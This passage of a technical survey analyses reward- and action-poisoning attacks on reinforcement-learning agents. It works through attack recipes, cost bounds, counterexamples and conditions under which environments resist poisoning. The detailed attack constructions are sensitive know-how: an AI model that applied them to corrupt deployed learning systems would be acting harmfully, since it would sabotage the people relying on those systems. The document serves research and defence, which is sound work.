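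On the grid, the benefit depended on where the hand-made attack started. Each set of target states forms a path along which each target action leads to the next target state. For one target policy, the state furthest from the start is the beginning of this path, so the hand-made attack was already efficient. For the other, that state is in the middle of the path, and TD3 cut the time from about 1,000 steps to 500.

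Although the attacks are short, training the attacker with TD3 took up to 5,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each, which is practical only with a simulator of both the environment and the learner. To attack a live system, the attacker would need an accurate model of the learner beforehand.

The same approach works in principle for any learner whose memory the attacker can read. Zhang and colleagues tried it on a deep Q-network, which replaces the table with a neural network, trained to balance a pole on a cart. The attacker wanted the network to perform as badly as possible. The normal reward is 1 per step, and the comparison attack always subtracted 1.1, so each step with the pole upright earned −0.1. The attack found by TD3 ruined the network's performance much faster. To keep the attacker's problem manageable, the researchers froze all but the last layer of the network, which made the learner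 much simpler than a typical deep Q-network.

### When can the attacker find the best attack?

McMahan, Wu and colleagues prove in *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) that an attacker can efficiently find an optimal attack if the victim's policy stays fixed. The attacker can replace any or all of the environment's state, the victim's observation of it, the chosen action and the reward, but only with allowed values, which may be restricted by, for example, a cap on reward changes. The attacker can score each step however it likes, for instance with a 1 whenever the victim picks the target action.

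They split every time step into four, one for each kind of interference. At each smaller step, the attacker's state contains what has happened so far in the current time step. The result is an ordinary Markov decision process whose best policy is the best possible attack. If rewards take only finitely many values, the size of this new process is polynomial in the size of the original environment. For the vacuum cleaner, the new process has at most 46 states. An attacker who knows the environment and the victim's policy can solve it in polynomial time, and one who knows neither can learn the solution from a polynomial number of interactions. A similar result holds for large environments if their transitions and rewards, and the victim's policy, are linear in a set of features.

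The victim's designer can use the same model to choose a policy that does well against the best attack on it. Finding such a policy is NP-hard, even approximately, if the attacker can falsify observations. If the attacker can't, it takes polynomial time in tasks of fixed length where the victim can observe the state and there are finitely many reward values. In a test on a 10-by-10 grid with lava cells, the victim normally scored 3, and the attacker could interfere only in two corner regions. Falsifying observations there reduced the score to −100, and replacing actions reduced it to −160. The defensive policy took a path between the two regions and still scored 3.

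These results have much less bearing on poisoning than they may seem to, because a victim with a fixed policy does not learn, so falsifying its rewards cannot change what it does. McMahan and colleagues extend the method to victims with a finite memory, but the attacker's problem then grows with the size of the victim's full policy table, which has one entry for every possible history.

A learner's memory is its Q-table, and the number of possible tables is enormous. If the vacuum cleaner rounded each of its four Q-values to one of 100 levels, there would be 100 million tables, and the attacker's 46 states would become 4.6 billion. With 100 states and two actions, there would be 10^400 tables. Even an algorithm that runs in polynomial time in the size of that problem would be too slow, so the attacker has to use recipes such as the Fast Adaptive Attack or approximate methods such as TD3,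 which aren't guaranteed to find the best attack.

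## What can an attacker not do when rewards must stay in their normal range?

Many rewards have a fixed range. Customers can give a product one to five stars, and a website that rewards its learner for clicks records either 0 or 1. If the learner rejects rewards outside this range, an attacker cannot make an action look worse than one that always earns the lowest normal reward. A cap on the size of each change would still let an attacker lower a reward of 0 to a small negative number.

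Some attacks already stay within this limit. The robot vacuum cleaner's rewards run from −2 to 1, and the cut to 0.45 that makes it clean lightly is well inside that range. But in the example with a rich and a poor state, rewards run from 0 to 1, so the limit rules out the reward of −1 that the non-target-only attack needs.

Rangi and colleagues study an attacker who stands between the learner and its environment. The learner plays T episodes of H steps each. The attacker can change rewards, as before, or replace the learner's action, in which case the learner attributes the resulting reward and next state to the action it chose. In one of their examples, a fleet of drones patrols a conservation area, and poachers might falsify both the reported rewards and the drones' actions. They define the attack cost as the total size of the reward changes plus the number of replaced actions.

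Replacing actions is a weak form of transition poisoning. An attacker who poisons transitions can send the learner to any state, but one who replaces actions can only send it where some available action would have taken it.

Rangi and colleagues assume that true and poisoned rewards all lie between 0 and 1, and that every action's average reward is above 0. The attack succeeds if the target action is strictly the best choice in every state at every step of the poisoned environment. They also assume that the attacker intervenes only when the learner takes a non-target action, to keep the total amount of poisoning from growing in proportion to T.

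### When a reward of 0 is still too high

Their counterexample has two states and two actions. Staying keeps the learner where it is, and switching takes it to the other state. Both always work. The average rewards are:

| | Stay | Switch |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| State 2 | 0.6 | 1 |

Episodes last two steps, and the target policy is to stay in whichever state the learner is in. Starting from state 1, it earns 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5.

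Suppose the learner instead switches at the first step and then stays in state 2. The attacker can lower the reward for switching from 1 only to 0. It can't change the 0.6 that follows, because staying is the target action in state 2. The learner therefore earns at least 0 + 0.6 = 0.6, which is more than the target policy earns. No attack on the rewards of non-target actions can make the target policy the best one, even if the attacker knows the environment perfectly. Without the range limit, the attacker could have succeeded by lowering the reward for switching to anything below −0.1.

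Once the attacker has lowered every non-target reward to 0, the target action is the better choice in a given state only if its own reward is larger than what the learner would gain in later rewards by deviating. In state 1, the target action's reward is 0.25. Deviating takes the learner to a state where the target policy earns 0.6 at the last step instead of 0.25, a gain of 0.35, so the learner still earns 0.1 more in total by deviating.

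In longer episodes, the learner has more time to benefit from a better state. With ten steps, the target policy earns 2.5 from state 1, while switching once and then staying earns at least 5.4. With only one step, the attack always succeeds, because switching earns 0, the target policy earns 0.25, and there are no later steps to make up the difference. A bandit also has no better state to move to, so lowering the other arms' rewards to 0 is always enough if the target arm's average reward is above 0.

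### How much of this depends on leaving target actions alone?

Rangi and colleagues' table of results lists reward manipulation with bounded rewards as infeasible, which is too strong unless the attacker is restricted to changing rewards for non-target actions. An attacker who shows the learner a reward of 1 for every target action and 0 for every other action can force any target policy, because a single deviation loses a full unit of reward that the learner can never make up. These rewards are all within the normal range. The drawback is that the amount of manipulation required grows in proportion to the number of episodes.

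In the counterexample, much smaller changes are enough. If the attacker shows the learner a reward of 0 for switching and raises the reward for staying in state 1 by slightly more than 0.05, the target policy earns more than 0.6 from state 1 and becomes the best policy. The learner stays twice in each episode, so the attacker changes the rewards by a total of more than 0.1 in every episode that starts in state 1. If every episode starts there, the changes total more than 100,000 over a million episodes.

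A smaller attack works if every episode starts in state 1. The target policy then never visits state 2, so the attacker can lower the reward for staying there without changing any reward the learner receives while following the target policy. If the attacker shows 0.25 for staying in state 2 and 0 for switching in either state, switching and then staying earns 0.25, compared with 0.5 for the target policy. The target action leads by exactly 0.25 in both states at both steps.

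This breaks the theorem's rule, because staying is a target action in state 2 too. But the learner only gets to state 2 by deviating. If its regret after T episodes is 10√T, it deviates at most 40,000 times in a million episodes. For each deviation, the attacker changes the reward by 1, plus another 0.35 if the learner then stays in state 2, so the changes total at most 54,000. After a hundred million episodes, the limit is 540,000, while raising the reward for staying in state 1 would require changes totaling more than 10 million. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* uses a rule that permits this attack, because it protects the rewards of target actions only in states that the target policy visits.

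If every episode starts in state 2, the attacker doesn't need to break the rule. The target policy earns 1.2 from there, while switching earns at most 0.25 once the attacker has lowered its reward to 0. Under the theorem, this still counts as a failure because staying is not the best choice at the first step in state 1, even though no episode starts there.

The attacker is in real difficulty only when some episodes start in each state:

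| Where episodes start | What the attacker does besides showing 0 for switching | How the attack cost grows |
|---|---|---|
| Always in state 2 | Nothing | With the number of deviations |
| Always in state 1 | Shows 0.25 for staying in state 2 | With the number of deviations |
| Half in each state | Raises the reward for staying in state 1, or lowers it in state 2 | By more than 0.05 per episode |

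In the last case, the target policy regularly visits both states, so a change to either target reward adds to the cost in a fixed share of all episodes. (The figure of 0.05 assumes that an attacker who lowers the reward in state 2 does so only at the second step, and that the learner keeps separate estimates for each step.)

The attacker might try to falsify the reward for staying in state 2 only when the learner has just arrived from state 1. This would not work against a learner that keeps one average for each state, action and step. It would mix the few falsified rewards with the many true ones from episodes that started in state 2, so its average would stay close to 0.6.

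Rangi and colleagues allow any distribution of starting states, so their example does show that some environments resist every low-cost attack on rewards alone. But it shows this only for some starting distributions, which they don't mention in their proof.

### Replacing actions instead of rewards

An attacker who can only replace actions does slightly better on the same example, but still fails because it can at best make trying to switch tie with the target policy. If the learner tries to switch in state 1 at the first step and the attacker lets it, the learner earns 1 and can then earn another 0.6 by staying in state 2. If the attacker makes it stay in state 1 instead, the learner earns 0.25 and can earn another 0.25 at the next step, which is the same total as the target policy earns.

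When staying and switching tie, the learner may keep choosing to switch indefinitely. The attacker can replace the action each time, so the environment receives only target actions. But in that case the learner never adopts the target policy, and the number of replacements can grow in proportion to T.

*Provably Efficient Black-Box Action Poisoning Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Lai, 2021) shows that an attacker can make a learner adopt a target policy just by replacing its actions, if the policy meets a condition. In its example, an attacker interferes with the brakes of a self-driving car. The first attack swaps two actions, so that the car brakes correctly when the learner chooses the target action and carries out the target action when the learner chooses the best one. The learner then comes to prefer the target action. But the attacker has to intervene at nearly every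 step once the learner has settled on that action, and the learner's real performance doesn't suffer, because the environment keeps receiving the best action.

Their better attack leaves target actions alone. When the learner deviates, the attacker executes the worst available action with probability w and the target action otherwise. "Worst" here means the action with the lowest Q-value if the learner follows the target policy afterwards. Every deviation then seems to lose w times the gap between the target action and the worst one. Since these losses add up to regret,

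expected number of deviations ≤ expected regret / (w × smallest gap),

where the smallest gap is the minimum over all states and steps. An attacker who knows the environment should set w to 1.

The condition is that this gap is positive in every state at every step, so the target action must never be the worst one. This is a much stronger requirement than the target not being the worst policy, which is how Liu and Lai describe it. A target policy that is excellent overall fails the condition if it chooses the worst action in a single state.

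In Rangi and colleagues' example, staying is the worse action in both states at both steps, so the two results do not conflict. When there are only two actions, a target action that is never the worst is always the best, so the condition allows only targets the learner would have found anyway. An attacker who can only replace actions, and who leaves target actions alone, therefore can't make the vacuum cleaner clean lightly.

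A third action can change this. Suppose the learner can also wait, which keeps it in the same state and gives a reward of 0.05. The attacker makes the learner wait whenever it tries to switch. Starting from state 1, a learner that tries to switch and then stays earns 0.30, compared with 0.5 for the target policy. The gap is 0.20 in state 1 and 0.55 in state 2, so the attack succeeds. The attacker can use waiting to punish deviations even though no sensible learner would choose to wait.

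Liu and Lai also give a version for an attacker who doesn't know the environment. To find the worst action, this attacker must estimate what each action would earn if the learner followed the target policy afterwards. It sets w to 1/H, so when the learner deviates, the attacker usually executes the target action instead. The environment then receives only target actions for the rest of an episode at least 37% of the time, whatever the learner does. The attacker bases its estimates on these stretches and gives them extra weight to make up for the stretches it leaves out. When it executes a bad action, it picks the one with the lowest plausible value given the data so far, so it tests the actions most likely to be the worst.

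The attacker's choice of bad action changes as its estimates improve, so ordinary regret guarantees may not hold. Liu and Lai therefore assume a stronger guarantee, in which the learner's regret stays low even when measured against the best policy for each episode separately. Their limit on the number of deviations then has two parts. One is roughly H times the regret divided by the smallest gap, and the other, which covers the search for the worst action, is

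307 × |S| × |A| × H⁴ × log(2|S||A|T/p) / (smallest gap)²,

where T is the total number of steps and p is a small probability of failure.

They tested the attack on three standard learners in a ring of ten states with five actions, for one billion episodes of ten steps each. They chose target policies at random after excluding the worst actions. The number of deviations and the number of replaced actions both grew roughly as log T, and the attack did nearly as well as one that knew the environment and used the same w. The theory does not explain this success. Average rewards lay between 0.2 and 0.8, so the smallest gap was at most 0.6, and the formula above then gives more than 12 billion deviations, which exceeds the 10 billion steps the learners took.

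### Combining both kinds of interference

An attacker who can both change rewards and replace actions does not need Liu and Lai's condition. In Rangi and colleagues' combined attack, the attacker does nothing when the learner takes the target action. When the learner chooses any other action, the attacker replaces it with the target action and shows the learner a reward of 0.

Lowering the reward to 0 alone failed in the counterexample because switching still took the learner to a better state, and replacing the action alone failed because it only produced a tie. When the attacker does both, a deviation leads to the same next states and later rewards as the target action, but it gives an immediate reward of 0 while the target action gives its usual reward. The margin in each state is therefore the target action's own average reward. In the counterexample, a learner that tries to switch in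 state 1 and then stays earns 0 + 0.25, compared with 0.5 for the target policy.

The poisoned environment is also a fixed one, so the learner's ordinary regret guarantee applies. Each deviation adds at least the smallest average reward of any target action to the regret, which gives

number of deviations ≤ regret / (smallest average reward of a target action).

Rangi and colleagues assume a learner whose regret is Õ(√T), meaning that it grows no faster than √T, ignoring logarithmic factors. The number of deviations, the number of replaced actions and the total size of the reward changes are then all Õ(√T). Rangi and colleagues also claim that no attack can guarantee success with a lower order of manipulation. Their argument relies on a learner designed to tolerate corruption.

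If the learner's regret in the two-state example is 10√T, the combined attack allows at most 40,000 deviations in a million episodes. For each deviation in state 1, the attacker replaces one action and changes the reward by 0.25 on average. If replacing an action counts as changing a reward by one unit, the total change is at most 50,000 after a million episodes and at most 500,000 after a hundred million, wherever the episodes start. If half of the episodes start in each state, an attacker who changes only rewards must change them by a total of more than 5 million over the hundred million episodes. The comparison is rough because, in practice, replacing an action may be far harder or far easier than changing a reward by one unit.

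The attacker needs to know only its target policy and the lowest reward in the normal range, not the environment's rewards and transitions or the learner's algorithm. An attacker who also knows the average rewards can be less conspicuous. When the learner deviates, the attacker can show it the target action's average reward minus a margin ε, instead of 0. With a margin of 0.1, the learner sees 0.15 for switching in state 1 and 0.5 for switching in state 2. These rewards look ordinary, but the learner loses less from each deviation, and the limit on deviations rises from 40,000 to 100,000.

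The attacker does need control over the learner's actions, which is a great deal of power. From the first episode, the environment receives only target actions, whatever the learner chooses. An attacker who only wants the drones to avoid a certain valley has therefore succeeded before the learner has learned anything. The poisoning matters because it makes the learner choose the target actions by itself, so the attacker rarely has to intervene later.

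Rangi and colleagues say that the attack can force any target policy, but this depends on their assumption that every action has an average reward above 0. They describe the assumption as a way to avoid minor technicalities with ties, but it excludes many tasks, such as board games and mazes, where nearly every step gives a reward of 0 and only the end of the episode gives anything else. If the target action's average reward is 0, the combined attack makes every other action in that state look identical to it, so the learner has no reason to choose the target. If the smallest average reward is 0.001, the attack works in theory, but the limit on deviations is a thousand times the regret.

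The example with a rich and a poor state shows that this limit sometimes applies to every such attack, not just this one. In the poor state, the target action is to stay, which gives a reward of 0. The attacker can't show a reward below 0 for moving. It also can't make moving lead anywhere worse than staying does, because there are only two actions and staying already leads to the poor state nine times out of ten. The best it can do is again a tie. An attacker who could change the transitions freely would avoid the tie by making moving always lead to the poor state.

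The same pattern appears when several learners share an environment. *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Lai, 2023) studies learners whose rewards depend on each other's actions. The attacker has to make the target policy the only stable outcome, or the learners might settle on a different one. Liu and Lai prove that in some of these games, an attacker who only changes rewards or only replaces actions can't succeed while keeping the total changes growing more slowly than T, even if the attacker knows the game. Doing both works against all learners with low enough regret, and an attacker with a given target policy doesn't need to know the game in advance.

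### Attacking rewards in an unknown environment

The combined attacker can ignore the transitions because it makes every action in a state lead to the same place. An attacker who can change only rewards cannot do this, so even with no range limit, the penalties it needs depend on both the rewards and the transitions. A black-box attacker knows neither at the start.

Rangi and colleagues solve this by learning the rewards and assuming the worst about the transitions. The attacker records the true reward at every step. For each action in each state, it keeps an average and a confidence interval, a range that almost certainly contains the true average. When the learner deviates in state s at step h, the attacker shows it the reward

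L(s, target action) − ε + (H − h) × (L_min − U_max).

L(s, target action) is the lower end of the interval for the target action. L_min is the lowest lower end and U_max the highest upper end across all states and actions. H − h is the number of steps left after this one.

The target policy earns on average at least L(s, target action) now and L_min at each later step. A learner that deviates and then returns to the target policy can earn at most U_max at each later step. The formula sets the poisoned reward low enough to make the deviation worse by ε even if both of these extremes occur together, wherever the action leads.

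This caution makes the penalties larger than necessary. Suppose the attacker has perfect estimates of the rewards in Rangi and colleagues' two-state example. For switching in state 1 at the first step, the formula gives 0.25 − ε + (0.25 − 1) = −0.5 − ε. An attacker who also knew the transitions would need to show the learner only −0.1 − ε. If episodes last 100 steps, the two rewards are about −74 and −34. Normal rewards lie between 0 and 1, so even a crude check on the learner's inputs would catch both.

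The penalties are even larger with real estimates. The formula uses the extremes over all states and actions, so one rarely tried action keeps the penalty high everywhere. Under a successful attack, the learner soon stops trying most non-target actions, so the penalty stays high.

Rangi and colleagues give a proof that the attack nevertheless has a total cost of Õ(√T), and that not knowing the environment adds only a factor of about √(log T). The proof has a gap because it uses the learner's regret guarantee for fixed environments, but the poisoned rewards change as the attacker updates its estimates. Liu and Lai assumed a stronger guarantee for their attack on actions because of this difficulty. Very negative rewards may also increase the learner's regret. The result may well hold for many learners, but the proof doesn't establish it for all learners with Õ(√T) regret.

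Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning*, had already proposed U2, an attack for unknown environments that learns the transitions too. It targets a sequence of L learners that each spend T steps in the same environment, such as virtual assistants that separately adapt to their users. They also mention a dishonest seller who posts fake purchases and reviews to raise a product's ranking in an online shop, and who knows little about the market or the ranking algorithm.

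U2 uses the first few learners only to gather information. At every step, the attacker replaces their reward with a fair coin flip, 0 or 1. All actions are then equally good, so a competent learner will try them all many times, and in doing so it explores the environment for the attacker. If the learner neglected an action, it couldn't tell this environment apart from ones where that action gives slightly more or slightly less reward than the others. It would then choose badly in at least one of these environments, which contradicts the assumption that it is good at finding near-optimal policies.

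After each of these learners, the attacker works out which environments are consistent with the data. It stops exploring when the remaining uncertainty would add no more than a chosen amount m to any penalty. For all later learners, it uses penalties that would work in every environment still plausible. These penalties have the same form as the required penalty χ, but use the highest plausible Q-value for the non-target action, the lowest plausible value for the target policy and the smallest plausible share of visits.

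Rangi and colleagues give the total cost of U2 as Õ(T log L + L√T). This figure is not in the original paper, and they say in a note to their table that they derived it. It follows from the original theorem, which bounds the average cost per step over all L × T steps. The exploration uses on the order of log L learners, so it contributes about (log L)/L to the average, and multiplying by L × T gives T log L. If each later learner deviates about √T times, the remaining learners together add about L√T.

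Their table mislabels the setting as infinite-horizon, whereas U2 attacks learners that play in episodes and discount future rewards. T counts steps in the U2 paper but episodes in theirs, and U2's cost adds a fixed amount for each deviation to the reward changes. If episodes have a fixed maximum length, none of this affects how the cost grows.

The T log L term comes from giving each learner used for exploration coin-flip rewards for all of its T steps. Rangi and colleagues' attack has no exploration phase. Its total attack cost is about L√T when applied to L learners one after another. It can also attack a single learner, which U2 can't do because it would use up that learner on exploration. The difference in cost depends on the number of learners. Ignoring constants and smaller factors, if each learner runs for a million steps, exploration adds about 7 million to a cost of 1 million for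 1,000 learners, and about 12 million to a cost of 100 million for 100,000 learners.

U2 has three advantages that this comparison leaves out. Its penalties are within m of the smallest that would work, whereas Rangi and colleagues' penalties can exceed that minimum by an amount that grows with the length of the episode. Each learner's poisoned rewards also stay fixed throughout its training, so the proof can rely on ordinary guarantees. Finally, an attacker who has already watched other learners in the same environment can skip the coin flips and compute the penalties from those observations, which removes the T log L term.

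However, U2 places heavier demands on the environment and the learners. Every policy must visit every state. Each learner must also find a policy whose score is below the best score by no more than about a third of the smallest share of visits that any state receives under any policy. If that share is 1%, the learner must come within about 0.0035 of the best score, and with 100 states and two actions it may fail at most once in 1,600 attempts. A learner that does worse may not explore enough for the attacker to learn what it needs.

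## Which environments resist reward poisoning by their own structure?

Most of the attackers discussed so far can adjust the reward for each action separately. That works against a learner that keeps a separate estimate for every action in every state, but large environments have too many actions and states for this. A news site with a million articles can't show each one often enough to learn how many readers click on it. Its learner describes each article by a few numbers, called features, such as its length and how much it is about sport, and fits one formula to the clicks on all articles. If an attacker falsifies the clicks on one article, the formula changes, and so do the learner's estimates for similar articles, which may include the one the attacker wants to promote.

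### One formula for every action

The simplest case is the linear bandit, which has a single state. Each arm has a list of features x, and its average reward is x · θ, the sum of its features after each is multiplied by the matching weight in θ. All arms share the same weights, which the learner has to estimate. *When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?* (Wang, Xu and Wang, 2021) showed that some linear bandits resist every attack that changes the rewards by only a small total amount.

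An example constructed for this report has two features, each with a true weight of 0.5. The target arm has features (0.4, 0.4) and earns 0.4. Two rival arms have features (1, 0) and (0, 1) and earn 0.5 each. An attacker whose total change to the rewards must grow more slowly than T can't keep falsifying the target's reward, so a learner that pulls the target most of the time will find out that it earns 0.4. Any weights a and b that fit this satisfy 0.4a + 0.4b = 0.4, so a + b = 1. The rivals' estimated rewards are a and b, so they can't both be below 0.5. At least one rival therefore appears to beat the target by 0.1 or more, and the largest margin the attacker can achieve for the target is −0.1.

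Without the arm with features (0, 1), the attack would succeed. The attacker could show a reward of 0 for the remaining rival, and weights of 0 and 1 would fit everything the learner saw. Under those weights, the target's reward would be 0.4 higher than the rival's.

Wang and colleagues' own example has three arms with features (0, 1), (1, 2) and (−1, 2), and both weights are 1. The target is the first arm, which earns 1. However the attacker changes the first weight, the rewards of the other two arms add up to 4, so at least one of them is 2 or more. Here too, removing the third arm makes the attack possible, because changing the first weight to −2 lowers the second arm's reward from 3 to 0.

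In both examples, the average of the rivals' features is a multiple of the target's features, 1.25 times in one and twice in the other. More generally, if the target's reward is positive and the weights can be of any size, an attack is impossible exactly when some weighted average of the rivals' features equals the target's features multiplied by 1 or more. Whatever the weights, the rivals then earn at least as much on average as the target, so at least one rival earns as much as the target or more. In an ordinary bandit, every arm has its own feature, so no average of the rivals' features can be a multiple of the target's. Wang and colleagues derive from their test that ordinary bandits are always attackable, which agrees with the earlier bandit attacks.

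Robustness also depends on the learner. An environment counts as attackable only if attacks succeed against every no-regret learner, so one resistant learner is enough to make it unattackable. In the proof by Wang and colleagues, that learner is LinUCB, a standard algorithm that was not designed to withstand attacks. It fits the weights to the observed rewards and adds a bonus to arms whose rewards are still uncertain. A learner that ignored the features and kept a separate average for each arm would not be protected. In the example with weights of 0.5, the attacker could replace both rivals' rewards with 0, and the learner would settle on the target. Intrinsic robustness, as researchers call it, therefore requires both a suitable environment and a learner that uses its features.

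### Choices built from shared parts

*Adversarial Attacks on Combinatorial Multi-Armed Bandits* (Balasubramanian, Li and colleagues, 2023) studies learners that choose a combination of parts in each round, such as the roads in a route. The learner observes the outcome of each part it uses, and the attacker can falsify these outcomes. The attacker reports the worst possible outcome for every part outside the target combination. If the target then beats every other combination, the environment is attackable. If another combination still wins, some learner can resist every attack that falsifies outcomes only to a limited extent. The paper excludes ties because the result would depend on how the learner breaks them.

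For example, suppose each road has a travel cost between 0 and 1. The attacker wants a navigation system to take two roads with costs of 0.8 and 0.7 instead of a direct road with a cost of 0.3. Even if the attacker raises the observed cost of the direct road to 1, the direct road still costs less than the target route's total of 1.5. The attacker would also have to falsify the costs of the target route's roads on nearly every trip.

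The number of combinations also makes an attack harder. If a learner can include or leave out each of 50 parts, it has about 10^15 combinations. An attacker who treated each one as a separate arm might have to change the learner's estimate of each in turn, which could take longer than the whole run. Balasubramanian and colleagues therefore also require that the run length needed for success grow only polynomially with the number of parts. When an environment meets their condition, the amount of reward corruption needed to attack CUCB, a standard algorithm, grows like log T.

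They also construct an environment that is attackable under this definition if the attacker knows it in advance, but not if the attacker has to learn it during the attack. In the attacks on unknown environments described earlier, the attacker's lack of knowledge only increased the amount of manipulation needed.

### A test for environments with many states

*When Can You Poison Rewards?* extends these results to linear Markov decision processes, in which features determine both rewards and transitions. Each action a in each state s has a list of d features, φ(s, a). At step h of an episode, the average reward and the probability of moving to state s′ are

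r_h(s, a) = φ(s, a) · θ_h

P_h(s′ | s, a) = Σ φ_i(s, a) × P_h^(i)(s′)

where θ_h is a list of weights and the sum runs over the d features. Each P_h^(i) is a fixed distribution over next states, and the features determine how much each of them contributes. The Q-values are then linear in the same features, so a learner can estimate d numbers per step instead of one for every state and action. A table is the special case in which every state-action pair has a feature of its own.

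To find out whether a target policy is attackable, the paper looks for poisoned weights θ† that give it the largest possible margin:

maximise ε

subject to

1. Q†(s, target action) ≥ Q†(s, a) + ε for every other action a
2. φ(s, target action) · θ†_h = φ(s, target action) · θ_h
3. ‖θ†_h‖ ≤ √d

The margin and equality constraints apply at every step, in every state the target policy visits at that step. Q† is the Q-value under the poisoned rewards if the learner follows the target policy afterwards. The largest achievable margin is ε*, and the paper's theorem is that the environment is attackable if and only if ε* is positive.

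The margin constraint makes the target action the best choice in every state the target policy reaches. The equality constraint keeps the target action's rewards in those states unchanged, so the attacker doesn't need to alter any rewards while the learner follows the target policy. The last constraint limits the norm of the poisoned weight vector to the maximum that the paper allows for true weights. In the one-step example with weights of 0.5, the programme gives ε* = −0.1, as before.

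The programme is convex, so standard software can solve it quickly if there are finitely many states and actions. An attacker who would accept any of several policies can include them all in one programme if they visit the same states. Otherwise, the attacker has to test each policy separately.

### Why the sign of ε* matters

If ε* is positive, the attacker can use the poisoned weights. Whenever the learner deviates from the target policy, or is in a state that policy would not visit, the attacker replaces the true reward with the one those weights give. At all other times, the two rewards already agree. The learner therefore faces a fixed environment in which, according to the proof, every episode with a deviation loses at least ε* on average, so the attack cost is low by the usual regret argument.

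This half of the proof has a gap. The programme assumes that a learner returns to the target policy after deviating, but the deviation may lead to a state that the target policy never visits, where the programme doesn't check the other actions. When the learner uses a table, the attacker can lower the rewards for all actions in that state. With shared features, one of those actions might have the same features as a high-reward target action elsewhere, so the attacker can't lower its reward without changing the target action's reward too. Deviating could then be worthwhile even though ε* is positive. The programme could instead compare the target action with the best the learner could do after each deviation, and it would still be convex.

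The other half of the theorem requires a learner that resists attack when ε* is negative. The researchers use LSVI-UCB, which fits a linear formula for the Q-values to its past experience, working backwards from the last step, and adds a bonus for uncertainty. Suppose an attack made this learner follow the target policy in nearly every episode with only a small total change to the rewards. The learner would see a number of target rewards proportional to T, and the attacker could have falsified only a vanishing share of their total. Its estimates for the target actions would therefore approach the true values. Since it keeps choosing those actions, its estimates for other actions can be higher by at most an error that shrinks to zero. The researchers use these estimates to construct poisoned weights that satisfy the programme with a margin of at least 0, which contradicts a negative ε*. For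 ε* = 0, they give only a brief argument, limited to attacks of the kind the programme describes.

The paper calls the learner that resists the attack a standard algorithm, but the proof uses a modified version. This version pulls its estimates towards zero with a force that grows over time, and its regret guarantee rises from about √T to about T^(3/4). The pull is supposed to keep the estimates within the size limit, but it grows more slowly than the amount of data, so its effect weakens. In the one-step example, the length of the estimated weights stays below 0.5 according to the proof, but under a successful attack it would approach the true value of 0.71.

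This error matters only in environments where an attack is impossible because of the size limit. In the one-step example, an attack would fail with weights of any size, because the rivals' estimates must still add up to 1. When the learner uses a table, however, changing the reward for one action leaves the others unchanged, so the features offer no protection. The learner is then safe only if something limits the rewards the attacker can show it.

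### The two-state example again

The paper reports that its test gives ε* = −0.1 for Rangi and colleagues' counterexample, where the learner can stay or switch between two states for two steps, but the programme as printed doesn't give this number. Two states and two actions make four features, so the size limit allows weights with a length of up to 2, which is enough to show a reward of −1 for switching in both states. Starting from state 1, a learner that switches and then stays would earn −1 + 0.6 = −0.4, compared with 0.5 for the target policy. If episodes can start in either state, the largest margin the programme allows is about 1.66, so it would classify the example as attackable.

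Getting −0.1 also requires the poisoned rewards to stay between 0 and 1. The researchers probably intended this, since they keep true rewards in that range and explicitly restrict their black-box attacker to it. With that limit, a learner that switches and then stays still earns 0.1 more than the target policy. The programme would remain convex with the limit added.

The result also requires that some episodes start in each state, because the earlier attacks still work when every episode starts in the same state. With the range limit, ε* is then 0.25 for state 1 and 0.6 for state 2.

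The researchers note that a cap on each reward change, like the one behind the threshold Δ₃, could replace the size limit.

### When the attacker doesn't know the environment

In a linear bandit, an attacker who knows the features needs only the target arm's average reward to run the test. Wang and colleagues' attacker estimates it by first making the target look like the best arm. The learner then pulls the target often, and the attacker records the true rewards before replacing them. With this estimate, the attacker runs the test and, if the result is positive, starts the real attack.

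A longer first stage gives a better estimate but requires more falsified rewards. Against LinUCB over T rounds, a first stage of about √T rounds gives the lowest guaranteed bound on total corruption, which grows roughly like T^(3/4). Against Robust Phase Elimination, an algorithm designed to tolerate some corrupted rewards, the bound grows like T^(4/5). Ignoring constants and logarithms, the two bounds are about 32,000 and 63,000 over a million rounds. In simulations with 30 arms, 10 features and 10,000 rounds, the attack made both learners pull the target most of the time, and total corruption grew much more slowly after the first stage.

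One step of the attack on LinUCB is easy to notice. The learner's data still includes the false rewards for the target from the first stage, so the attacker corrects for all of them at once the next time the learner pulls the target. If the first stage lasts 1,000 rounds and the false rewards were too high by 0.5 on average, the attacker has to subtract about 500 from a single reward. A learner that accepts only rewards in the normal range would reject that reward. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that a learner could notice the change in rewards between the two stages.

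The black-box attack in *When Can You Poison Rewards?* uses the same two stages but spreads the correction over many later visits. In the first √T episodes or so, the attacker steers the learner towards the target policy and records the true rewards along the way. It then estimates how much better each other action might be and looks for penalties that would outweigh this without affecting the target actions. The cost grows like

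d^(3/2) × H^(5/2) × S × T^(3/4),

ignoring constants and logarithms, where S is the number of states.

The guarantee requires a learner of the UCRL type. The attacker must have a set of states that contains every starting state and that the learner cannot leave by any action, and it must see enough variety in the data to estimate what it needs. The margin found in each stage must also be large enough. Finally, the guarantee rests on the assumption that the learner's regret stays low even though its rewards change between the stages. Rangi and colleagues needed a similar assumption in their proof for unknown environments but did not state it.

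If either stage fails to find a margin, the algorithm reports that the environment is not attackable. The researchers note that this label is too strong because a different attack might still work. A failed attempt therefore gives a defender no evidence that the environment is safe.

The guarantee is also too loose to be useful for runs of realistic length. With 20 states, 10 features and episodes of 10 steps, the factors in front of T^(3/4) multiply to 200,000. After a million episodes, the formula limits the attacker's total change to the rewards to about 6 billion. But the learner receives only 10 million rewards by then, and the attacker can change each by at most 1, so the total can never exceed 10 million. The formula gives a lower limit than this trivial one only after about 10^17 episodes. Real attacks may need far smaller changes than the formula suggests.

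### Testing the prediction on control tasks

Few realistic tasks are linear in features a designer could write down. The researchers therefore used CTRL, a method that trains neural networks to find features in which a task's rewards and transitions are approximately linear. They applied it to three simulated control tasks and gave the attacker a different goal in each. They obtained each target policy by training a learner on rewards that encouraged the attacker's goal.

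CTRL's training is partly random, so each run produces different features. The researchers calculated ε* for each set of features. For each task, they collected 100 versions with a positive ε*, which they classed as vulnerable, and 100 with a zero or negative ε*, which they classed as robust. A white-box attacker then attacked each version for up to 20,000 episodes.

| Task | Attacker's goal | Attack succeeded, classed vulnerable | Attack failed, classed robust |
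|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah, a two-legged running robot | Run backwards | 100% | 91% |
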